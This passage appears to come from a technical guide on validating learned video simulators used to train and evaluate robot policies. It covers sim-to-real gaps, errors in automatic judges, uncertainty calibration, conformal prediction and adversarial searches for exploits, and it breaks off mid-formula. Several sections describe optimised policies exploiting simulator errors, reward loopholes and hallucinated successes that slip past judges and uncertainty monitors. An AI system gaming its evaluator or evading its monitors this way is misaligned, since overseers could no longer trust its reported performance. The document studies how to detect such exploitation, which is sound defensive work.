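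The main comparison covered eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a policy for a two-armed robot, on five tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode started from real camera images and ran for eight seconds, with the policy reacting to the generated video. People then judged whether the policy had succeeded at the task.

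The simulator ranked the checkpoints accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, but the simulated rates were too low. People scored the videos, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain the shortfall. A plausible cause is the simulator's difficulty with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

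The team also tested five checkpoints in altered scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then rebuilt each scene with real objects. For the strongest checkpoint, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Across these kinds of change, its predictions had an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the real results. All five checkpoints did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to rank on that test.

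This is good evidence that such a simulator can help developers choose between checkpoints. However, the checkpoints had learned from real demonstrations by human operators, not from practice in the Veo simulator. They are anchor policies in this respect, so the study measures a sim-to-real gap but not the exploitability gap.

### Replaying a policy's recorded actions

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement for a simulator called HF-WM. They used 90 real sessions from each of six general-purpose robot policies, matched so that every policy faced the same situations. For each of the 540 sessions, HF-WM received the first image and the actions the policy had taken, and generated the rest of the episode. GPT-5 then judged from the videos whether each task had succeeded.

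The Pearson correlation was 0.983, the Spearman correlation was 0.956 and the mean value error was 2.41 points. The MMRV was 0.002, all of it from one pair of policies that HF-WM scored equally but whose real results differed by one success in 90.

These numbers are easier to achieve than they look because the actions came from the real run. In a closed-loop test like the Veo study, an early error in the video changes the policy's later actions. In replay, if the real gripper missed a cup and the policy went back for it, the recorded actions already include the second attempt. Replay also needs a recording of the policy on the real robot, so the depot's engineers can't use it to predict how a policy will behave before its first real run. It is useful for testing whether a simulator predicts the right outcome from the right actions.

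The six policies competed on a public leaderboard and had not trained in HF-WM, so this study doesn't measure an exploitability gap either.

### Which way the errors run

Even if a simulator underestimates real performance in tests, as in the Veo study, a policy that does well in it may do worse in reality. This can happen if the simulator underestimates how well familiar behaviour works but overestimates how well unfamiliar behaviour works.

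Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found this pattern with an early version of WorldGym, a learned video simulator for scoring robot policies. They used a hand-built simulator, LIBERO, in place of the real world. They tested OpenVLA, an openly available robot model whose runs in LIBERO had supplied part of the learned simulator's training data. They ran 32 episodes in each of four task groups, then added random noise to the policy's actions to make it behave in unfamiliar ways.

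| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | −22 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72% | 56% | −16 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% | −28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47% | 16% | −31 |
| With noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% | +41 |
| With noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% | +22 |
| With noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% | +12 |

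Quevedo and colleagues point out that the learned simulator preserved the order of the four task groups and the order of the three noisy policies. However, it ranked a nearly useless policy above a fairly good one. With the four task groups weighted equally, the policy without noise succeeds 66% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the learned simulator, while the slightly noisy policy succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the learned simulator. The uncertainty on these averages is large enough that the order of 42% and 50% could easily be reversed, but far too small to explain why the learned simulator failed to show the 57-point difference in LIBERO.

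An optimised policy, like the noisy ones, takes actions that differ from those in the log. Its gap between simulated and real results may well be larger, because training pushes it towards the simulator's errors, which noise reaches only by chance.

One likely source of the optimism is that robot recordings consist mostly of successes. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe simulators in which the object rises with the gripper even after a missed grasp. To measure the problem, they altered recorded arm movements to make 160 test cases over 54 tasks, and three people inspected each generated video for faults. Before corrective training, their simulator followed the commanded movements more closely than the four simulators they compared it with, yet 48% of its videos showed an implausible interaction between robot and object. Training it against a model of human fault-finding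 cut this to 6%.

A standard composite score for video quality on recorded actions fell slightly during that training, from 72.84 to 72.51, so it did not reflect the improvement. The inspectors had no real video of the altered movements for comparison. They could tell that a cup shouldn't float, but they would accept a video in which the gripper plausibly held a cup that would have slipped in reality.

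Tu and colleagues found a related weakness in six rivals of the simulator HF-WM, which they tested on 100 successful and 100 failed real runs. They used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared these with the commanded actions. All six rivals had larger errors on the failed runs. The most accurate rival's error rose from 0.445 on successful runs to 0.712 on failed ones, while HF-WM's rose only from 0.328 to 0.336. HF-WM had been trained on deliberately altered actions, such as reopening the gripper mid-grasp.

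In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared generated and real success rates on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a carton. Rival simulators from a public competition often overestimated success. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates, though Ma and colleagues still list over-optimistic predictions about failed contact as a problem to solve. They compared rates by task and by steps within each task, so the results show that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. This is weaker evidence than showing that it can distinguish good policies from bad ones.

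The study's headline figure of 324,000 "rollouts" counts short segments, 20 to 30 of which make up one episode, so the number of complete episodes is between about 11,000 and 16,000. GigaWorld-1's advertised 14.9% advantage is in an average of six video measures, such as image quality and how closely the arm follows its path, and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates.

Some automatic video measures correlate negatively with human scores. Ma and colleagues had people score complete episodes on whether the outcome matched the real one and how faithful the video was, then correlated these scores with automatic measures across competition entries. Frame-to-frame consistency of the robot and objects correlated at 0.88, but background consistency correlated at −0.45. A simulator that generates a motionless video has a perfectly consistent background but is useless for evaluating a policy.

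### Errors in the automatic judge

A video simulator outputs images, so a person or a model has to judge whether the parcel ended up in the right bin. The Veo study used people, but they are slow and expensive, and most teams would prefer a vision-language model. If they use one, its mistakes become part of the measured gap.

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of true successes and wrongly accepts a fraction b of failures. A policy that really succeeds in a fraction p of its simulated episodes will receive the score

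s = ap + b(1 − p).

Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on videos with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of successes in LIBERO but only 81% in recordings of a real robot, and it rarely marked a failure as a success. Suppose a judge accepts 81% of successes and, for illustration, 5% of failures. Policies that succeed 80% and 20% of the time would then score about 66% and 20%. The scores still rise linearly with the true success rate, so the judge's errors don't lower the correlation, but they shrink the difference between the policies from 60 points to 46.

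If a and b are known and the same for every policy, engineers can solve the equation for p, but neither condition is safe to assume. GPT-4o was tested on real recordings and LIBERO videos, whereas in practice a judge must score generated videos, in which objects may blur or vanish at the critical moment. The error rates can also differ between policies, which matters most when the same judge supplied the reward during training. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, trained a robot policy on a vision-language model's verdicts. Such a policy may learn movements that the judge wrongly scores as successful, which raises b for that policy but not for the anchors. A different judge, or a person, should score the final evaluation.

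Agreement figures can mislead when a model is used to judge simulated results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict human scores from 0 to 3. Scores of 2 and 3 mean that the simulated outcome matched the real one, with poor or good video respectively, and scores of 0 and 1 mean that it didn't. On more than 5,000 videos, the model matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement. But confusing a 1 with a 2 reverses the judgement of whether the outcomes matched. About 11% of the videos were off by one level, and we can't tell from the overall figures how many of those errors were between 1 and 2. The correlation with human scores was 0.76, which is a more cautious summary of the model's agreement with people.

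The same study found that a vision-language model judged physical realism poorly. Its ratings of contact, friction and force had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores. Engineers at the depot should therefore have people check a random sample of verdicts for each policy, with extra attention to close calls. They should also estimate a and b separately for the optimised policy.

### How little a handful of policies can show

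Each correlation treats a policy as one data point, however many trials went into it. Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives a 95% interval for a correlation r over n policies:

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) ).

The depot's correlation of 0.87, from six policies, has a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.99. HF-WM's 0.983, also from six policies, has an interval of about 0.84 to 0.998. The Veo study's 0.86 for altered scenes is based on only four kinds of change, and its interval includes zero. For Habitat's nine policies, the interval was −0.55 to 0.75 before the settings changed and 0.41 to 0.97 afterwards. Because both tests used the same nine policies, the improvement is more convincing than the overlapping intervals suggest.

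The formula assumes that the policies are independent draws from a population and that their scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. Successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives. More importantly, even a very narrow interval would describe only policies like those in the sample, and adding more anchors would not make the optimised policy one of them.

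With 90 trials per policy, a real success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. HF-WM's average error of 2.41 points is therefore better evidence of how well it reproduced those particular sessions than of how well it predicts the policies' long-run success rates. Using matched sessions reduces the noise in the difference between simulated and real results, because a difficult arrangement of objects lowers both scores. Such paired trials can also help correct a simulator's average bias, provided they come from the policy being evaluated.

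### What success rates leave out

Suppose two parcel-sorting policies each succeed 80% of the time, but when they fail, one drops the parcel gently back on the belt and the other crushes it. If the simulator also gives both a success rate of 80%, the mean value error and the MMRV are both zero, the best possible result, even if the simulator never shows a crushed parcel. Ranking by success rate can also place a clumsy but harmless policy below an effective one that occasionally strikes the frame.

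Ma and colleagues say a simulated evaluation should preserve a policy's risk profile, among other things, but they score only whether the task outcome matches and how faithful the video is. Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour directly and reproduced some of it on the real robot with props, but they present these cases as examples and do not compare simulated and real rates of harm.

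The engineers could compute the same five measures for damage by letting Jᵢ and Ĵᵢ stand for the real and simulated rates of damaging episodes, but they would have too little data. At the depot's tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, 640 real trials (80 for each of eight policies) would produce an average of 0.64 damaging episodes in total, so most of the real rates would be zero. If all of them were zero, the correlation would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero, and a simulator that never predicted damage would have a mean value error of zero.

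## Checking whether the simulator knows when it is wrong

A simulator can be useful at the depot without being right about every grasp, as long as it flags its doubtful predictions. The engineers could then discount the simulated episodes that depend on those predictions and try the same situations on the real belt. Many learned simulators attach an uncertainty score to each prediction. But the score can also be wrong, and training tends to lead the policy to states where the simulator is wrong and the uncertainty score is low.

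### Where the uncertainty score comes from

When the arm lifts a half-empty box, the contents shift, so identical lifts can end differently. Statisticians call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as recordings accumulate. Even a perfect simulator might predict a 10% chance that a slow vertical grasp of that box will slip. A learned simulator's 10% estimate for a fast sideways grasp, which the log hardly contains, may be little more than a guess.

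A network with a probabilistic output predicts a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The spread can describe randomness well in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones the network has to extrapolate both the mean and the spread. Engineers therefore often train an ensemble of networks, fitted to the same log from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ.

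Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such scores. Those that generally tracked the simulator's error best combine both kinds of uncertainty. If network i of N predicts a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the ensemble variance is

u² = (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average randomness the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose three networks predict that a parcel will slip by 4, 5 and 9 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 2. The first term is 4 and the second about 4.7, so u is about 2.9 millimetres.

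Video simulators can have billions of parameters, so an ensemble of them takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) instead regenerates a rollout from different random noise and penalises it if the outcome changes. Other teams train a separate network to predict the simulator's error from the generated video and the actions. This network needs training examples with known real outcomes, so its training data has the same gaps as the log.

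### Pessimistic training

Two methods from 2020 use the score during policy training. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts it from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOReL* (2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. An unknown one earns a reward of −κ and sends the simulated episode into a halt state that it can't leave. Under MOPO, a fast sideways grasp can still be worthwhile if its predicted reward is high enough, whereas under MOReL it ends the episode. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO to train policies for real robots.

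MOPO's performance guarantee holds only if u is never smaller than the simulator's true error. Nobody can verify this for actions missing from the log, so practical versions use a plausible substitute. Sources describe this substitute differently. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says the MOPO penalty is typically ensemble disagreement, while Lu and colleagues report that the original used the largest spread predicted by any one network, which measures randomness. The settings also matter a great deal. On one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's score from 25 to 106 by changing the penalty's weight, the number of networks and the length of the rollouts.

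Pessimism makes validation harder in one respect. Training the policy to maximise r̂ − λu removes behaviour that depends on simulator errors where u is high, leaving behaviour that depends on errors where u is low. Because training lowers u directly, a low average u on the finished policy's rollouts is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on them.

### The check, step by step

To find out whether the score can be trusted for the optimised policy, the engineers need real outcomes to compare it with:

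1. Freeze the simulator, the uncertainty score and the policy. Retraining any of them means starting again.
2. Run the optimised policy on the real belt, behind guards and with parcels nobody minds losing. Save every transition and every whole episode, and set aside a similar sample of logged data that played no part in fitting the simulator.
3. Give the simulator each recorded history and action, and note whether the real next outcome lies inside the interval it predicts.
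4. For each whole episode, generate many simulated rollouts from the same starting state with the recorded actions, and note whether their range of final outcomes includes the real one. These ranges can be far too narrow even when the one-step intervals are sound, because errors build up.
5. Plot the error against the uncertainty score and compute their rank correlation.
6. Draw a risk-coverage curve, described below.

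Suppose the engineers do this for 1,000 logged transitions and 1,000 from the optimised policy, and count how often the parcel's real position falls inside the interval.

| Stated coverage | Observed on the log | Observed for the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 31% |
| 80% | 79% | 54% |
| 90% | 91% | 63% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

The average gap is one percentage point on the log and about 24 points for the optimised policy, where intervals that should miss one position in ten miss more than a third. The engineers should compute error bars by resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring transitions resemble each other, so 1,000 transitions from ten episodes contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

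Some predictions are probabilities of an event, such as the parcel staying in the gripper. For these, the engineers can sort n predictions into bins of similar probability. If bin m has nₘ predictions with average probability qₘ, and the event happens in a fraction fₘ of them, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |fₘ − qₘ|.

The Brier score needs no bins. With yᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

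BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose the simulator gives 800 grasps a 95% chance of holding, and 600 hold. It gives another 200 grasps a 60% chance, and 100 hold. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18, and the Brier score is 0.234. A simulator that gave every grasp a 70% chance, the overall average, would have an ECE of zero and a better Brier score of 0.21, but its predictions would not distinguish good grasps from bad ones. Predictions therefore need to be sharp as well as calibrated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

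A risk-coverage curve shows whether the uncertainty score identifies the bad predictions. Coverage is the share of rollouts that the engineers keep after rejecting the most uncertain ones, and risk is the error among those they keep. For example, if the simulator predicts the wrong outcome for 40 of the optimised policy's 200 real episodes, the risk at full coverage is 20%.

| Share kept | Episodes kept | Wrong predictions | Remaining error |
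|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Rejecting the least certain predictions reduces the error at first and then stops helping, because one in ten of even the most certain predictions is wrong. A stricter threshold can't remove those errors. The score is better than a useless one, which would leave the error near 20% throughout, but a perfect score would have eliminated every error by the second row. Rejecting half the episodes would also leave the engineers with no simulated evidence about half of the policy's work, possibly the half in which it damages parcels.

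### Why good calibration on the log can disappear

A simulator's calibration depends on the states and actions used to measure it. Suppose 99% of logged grasps are ordinary ones that hold 90% of the time, as the simulator predicts. The other 1% are fast sideways grasps, which the simulator predicts will hold 99% of the time but which hold only 30% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the log is 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, which looks excellent. Training favours the sideways grasp because its predicted success rate is higher. If the optimised policy uses it every time, the ECE on that policy's grasps is 0.69. An uncertainty penalty would do little to prevent this, because a 99% prediction has little uncertainty to penalise.

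Ensembles can fail in the same way if their members share an error. Suppose network i predicts

μᵢ = y + b + eᵢ,

where y is the true outcome, b is an error common to all the networks and eᵢ is the network's own error. The difference between any two predictions is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels out. Adding more networks gives a better estimate of the spread of eᵢ but reveals nothing about b. The depot's networks would probably share errors about sideways grasps, as two simulators trained on halves of its log would.

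Long rollouts cause a further problem in simulators that compress camera images into a hidden state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that in Dreamer, a widely used design of this kind, ensemble disagreement reflects local uncertainty but does not reliably reflect the error that accumulates over a long rollout. Rollouts drift towards hidden states common in the training data, where disagreement falls even as the prediction moves further from reality. At the depot, a simulated parcel that should have fallen might turn into one held securely in the gripper, and every later prediction would look routine.

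*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to uncertainty scores computed from the prediction itself, which can stay low in situations the simulator has never encountered. It proposes learning a separate doubt value for each predicted state and compounding it along the rollout, so that later states aren't fully trusted again just because they look familiar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) proposes a filter that blocks actions when epistemic uncertainty passes a calibrated threshold, but warns that predictions can be biased even in states the training data covers well.

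### Tests on small simulators

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) added a correction step to the training loop. An agent plans with the simulator, acts in the environment and records the results. Some of the data train the simulator, and the rest train a small function that adjusts the simulator's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. If events with a predicted probability of 80% happen 60% of the time, the function changes 80% to 60%.

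They tried this on stock ordering with sales records from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Correction reduced combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793, about 18%, although the paper's text puts the gain at 14%. The orders did not affect the customer demand that the model predicted, so this test lacked the feedback that causes trouble at the depot. That feedback was present in robot-control tasks, where the physics simulator MuJoCo stood in for reality. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected version approached the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, sooner than the uncorrected one.

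In the control tasks, the calibration data came from the planner's own rollouts, which is the right source. But Malik and colleagues mainly report returns, which show that correction speeds up learning but not how often the simulator's intervals contained the true outcome under the final policy. They also prove that a policy has the same value under a calibrated simulator as under the true dynamics. For the depot, the two values would be equal only if the simulator were calibrated on the states and actions the optimised policy reaches, and a test on the old log can't establish that.

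Lu and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on policies that had exploited a learned simulator. They trained policies without a penalty and selected the five whose simulated returns most exceeded their real ones, again using MuJoCo as the real environment. They recorded the uncertainty score at each step of those policies' simulated rollouts. Then they loaded each simulated state and action into MuJoCo to get the true next state and measure the learned simulator's error.

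On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the error was 0.82 on data from other policies and 0.61 on the exploiting policies' rollouts. On Hopper, it was 0.79 on both. Testing on ordinary held-out data can therefore considerably overstate how well an uncertainty score tracks error on exploits, though the size of the gap depends on the system.

The scores were also better at ranking errors than at raising accurate alarms. For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93, so a randomly chosen large error received a higher score than a randomly chosen smaller one 93% of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over possible thresholds, was only 0.25. Large errors were so rare that even with a low false alarm rate, false alarms outnumbered genuine ones.

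This is the most relevant of the older experiments, but the depot's problem is harder in two ways. A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty would already have learned to avoid many of the errors the score detects, so the remaining exploits might be harder to find. Also, Lu and colleagues could reproduce any simulated state in MuJoCo, but the engineers can't do that with a real parcel.

### Conformal prediction and its central assumption

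Conformal prediction turns measured errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage, without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Engineers take n real transitions not used to fit the simulator, compute the prediction error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they choose the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, which is the 451st error when there are 500 transitions. If that error is 12 millimetres, every new interval extends 12 millimetres either side of the predicted position.

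The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new transitions would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 451 at least 90% of the time. The 90% is an average over all transitions, and coverage can be much lower for a rare type of grasp.

A new policy breaks exchangeability because it produces different states and actions. Repeated updates also cause what *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls feedback covariate shift, in which each policy depends on data that earlier policies collected and determines what data come next. The standard guarantee doesn't apply in this setting.

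One correction gives more weight to old transitions that resemble those of the new policy. In the version that Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply to learned simulators, the weight is

w(s, a) = [d_new(s)/d_old(s)] × [π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)],

where d is how often a policy reaches a state and π is how often it chooses an action there. They tested this on 192 transitions from 15 episodes of a real Franka robot arm. They resampled the transitions to make small movements common in the calibration data and large ones common in the test data. They had chosen movement size without looking at the simulator's errors, which turned out to be larger on larger movements. The table shows the results for intervals with a stated coverage of 90%.

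| Difference between the two samples (total variation) | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Weighting restored the coverage, but at the largest shift the 500 calibration transitions were equivalent to only about 73 equally weighted ones. This effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls when a few weights dominate. Capping the weights at 5 raised it to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The experiment did not include an optimised policy, and Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling along only one measured dimension, the size of the movement.

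The method also requires that the old policy had some chance of taking each of the new policy's actions. If the log contains no fast sideways grasps, π_old is zero for them and there is nothing to reweight. The weights are also hard to estimate from camera images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that this difficulty has held back practical use. Estimating d_new properly requires a sample of states that the new policy reaches. A robot that collects those states also records what happens next, so the engineers could skip the reweighting and calibrate directly on those outcomes.

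Other corrections have different drawbacks. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety radius after each update by β‖π_new − π_old‖, where ‖π_new − π_old‖ is the size of the policy change and β bounds how strongly such a change can affect the error. This works for small updates if the engineers can justify β, but a large change may require a radius too wide to be useful. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) keeps the controller within the region covered by its calibration data, which rules out some new behaviour. It must still assume that errors under the running controller are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and it supports that assumption by collecting calibration data with varied starting states and goals.

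The most direct remedy is to freeze the optimised policy and calibrate on its own real episodes. Exchangeability is then a reasonable assumption as long as parcels and belt conditions stay the same. For a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the conformal rule needs at least 999 calibration examples to give a finite interval. One-step transitions would supply that number quickly, but an episode has 300 steps, so a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 per step could mean a miss in up to 30% of episodes. To guarantee a miss in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes, the rule needs at least 999 real episodes.

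### Tests on video simulators

Work on calibrated uncertainty for video is recent. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge in models that generate video from text, but it gives only one overall estimate for each task. Robot policies need more detailed estimates, because a video can be accurate everywhere except at the robot's fingertips.

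*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called C3. It attaches a small network to an action-conditioned video simulator and trains the network to predict the probability that each tiny part of the generated video is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. The training loss, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

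C3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 on 83 held-out trajectories from DROID, a large set of robot recordings. Its ECE was 0.0998 on 50 new trajectories from a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper decorations, which is good average calibration under visible changes. However, the correlation between confidence and error on DROID was only −0.149, so the confidence score was a weak guide to which parts of a video were wrong. Most parts had small errors, and an average over all of them can hide a serious fault in the few that show the grasp.

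Mei and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. They generated the videos from recorded robot actions, and the unfamiliar conditions mostly changed how the scene looked. They did not test calibration on rollouts of a policy optimised in the simulator.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a learned error predictor during policy training. It takes eight generated frames, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and produces a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To create training targets, they generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with the real frames on visual features, depth and motion, then added a measure of image quality. Policy training multiplies the reward R by the score's complement:

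R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

With their usual setting of α = 0.3, even a success with the worst possible hallucination score keeps 70% of its reward. A hallucinated success therefore earns the policy more reward than a failure, which earns none.

Adding the score to the training method raised average success in LIBERO, the hand-built robot simulator, from 60.9% to 63.7%. Success rose by eight points on the Spatial tasks but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on the Goal tasks. Raising α to 1 lifted Goal success to 66.2%, so the right penalty varies between tasks, and choosing it requires results from outside the learned simulator. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the strongest rival in 29, a difference that chance could easily produce.

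Chen and colleagues also compared the score with human judgements of 50 short generated videos, 18 of which people marked as hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than chance, although it makes up a quarter of the training target. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks hallucinated videos above the others, so it doesn't show what a score of 0.2 means.

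The paper does not say that those 50 videos came from the optimised policy, so the result can't show whether the score still works after a policy has been trained against it. Testing this would require people to label videos from the policy at several stages of training. If the AUROC fell as the simulated reward rose, the policy would probably be learning to produce hallucinations that the score misses.

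## Searching for policies that exploit the simulator

An uncertainty score can miss errors that a policy has learned to exploit, so engineers can also search for those errors directly. They look for behaviour that scores far better in the simulator than it would on the real belt, then test it on the belt.

In safety testing, adversarial search usually means keeping the policy fixed and varying the conditions until it fails, as Choromanski and colleagues did when they looked for dangerous behaviour in the Veo simulator. At the depot, an engineer might try wet cardboard, glare on the cameras or two parcels stuck together. This search looks for low simulated returns, so it finds a failure only if the simulator predicts it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a parcel stays in the gripper, the search records a success. To find such errors, engineers have to vary the actions or the policy and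 look for simulated returns that are falsely high.

### The procedure

Ideally, the search would look for the policy with the largest difference between real and simulated return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives its adversary exactly this goal. But the engineers would then need a real return for every policy the search considers, and it may consider millions. In practice they search in the simulator and save real trials for the results. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* outlines a test of this kind. For the depot, the full procedure would be:

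1. Freeze the simulator and impose the limits that the real controller will enforce on speed, grip force and reach.
2. Set a search budget at least as large as the training budget, counted in simulated steps. Training was itself a search of that size, so a smaller one could easily miss an exploit that training found.
3. Search for actions or policies that maximise simulated return. Then run a separate search that maximises return plus disagreement between simulators.
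4. Group the results into clusters that seem to depend on the same error.
5. Run a sample from each cluster on the real belt, or in a trusted simulator if a real trial would be too dangerous.
6. Report the exploitability gap, the share of candidates that failed, and the number that nobody ran.

With two simulators, the objective for the separate search in step 3 can be

F(x) = Ĵ₁(x) + λ[Ĵ₁(x) − Ĵ₂(x)],

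where x is a candidate, Ĵ₁ is its return in the simulator under test, Ĵ₂ is its return in the other one and λ sets the weight on disagreement. This is the reverse of pessimistic training, because it rewards doubtful predictions instead of penalising them. Suppose λ = 1 and an ordinary grasp scores 0.95 in the first simulator and 0.94 in the second, so F is 0.96. A strange grasp that scores 0.90 and 0.40 has an F of 1.40 and comes out well ahead. The search for simulated return alone is still necessary, because the two simulators may share an error and agree on a false success.

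Clustering prevents the engineers from running 50 real trials on 50 versions of the same exploit. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* lists some useful categories of things a policy might exploit, including visual artefacts, reward loopholes, contact hallucinations and termination mistakes. At the depot, a parcel might vanish behind the arm and reappear in the bin (a visual artefact), or the automatic judge might accept a parcel balanced on the bin's rim (a reward loophole). The gripper might lift a parcel it barely touches (a contact hallucination), or the episode might end as a success just before a parcel falls out of the bin (a termination mistake).

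### Ways to search

The simplest method is to repeat the original training from different random starting points. Each run may find a different exploit, and comparing the runs shows whether the first result was typical. But they all use the same algorithm, so they may all miss the same exploits.

Gradient-based search takes advantage of the fact that a neural network is differentiable. The engineers choose a sequence of actions a, compute how a small change to each would affect the simulated return, and adjust them all:

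a ← a + α∇ₐĴ(a),

where α is the step size. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, use this method to control simulated robots. At every time step, their controller takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with one gradient step and executes the first action of the best one. This requires 15 evaluations of the learned simulator, compared with 9,216 for the sampling method it replaces.

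Gradient search is fast, but it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a much better sequence exists elsewhere. Its gradients also become noisier over long rollouts. In a pendulum task, Spieler and Behnke found that the gradients' variance rose much more sharply with the planning horizon under the learned dynamics than under the true ones. An episode at the depot has 300 steps, so the engineers would do better to search short segments, starting from many points along recorded and simulated episodes.

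Those starting points matter a great deal. On Humanoid Run, where a simulated body has 24 controls, Spieler and Behnke replaced the five sequences from the policy with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps instead of one. The average return fell from 531 to 7, out of a possible 1,000. These returns come from the physics simulator that stood in for reality, so they don't show whether the search from random starts failed to find high predicted returns or found high predictions that were false. Still, a search for exploits should start from the optimised policy and its earlier versions as well as from random points.

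Evolutionary and other sampling methods need no gradients. They generate many candidates, keep those with the highest scores, produce variations of them and repeat. This suits a simulator whose reward comes from a judge that outputs only yes or no, since that output provides no gradient. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned the fireball exploit in Doom this way. However, these methods need a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of controls and time steps.

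Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which can respond to what it observes and set up an exploit many steps in advance. The engineers should include it because it most closely resembles the original training, along with at least one other kind of method. The resulting policy also shows how often an agent could reach simulator errors from ordinary starting states, whereas an action sequence only shows that the simulator is wrong from one starting state.

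### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It belongs to black-box safety validation, in which the tester can run a system and observe the results but needs no access to its internal workings. The method treats the search for a failure as a reinforcement learning problem. An adversary chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, and receives the total reward

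Σₜ log p(xₜ) − C × 1[no failure occurred],

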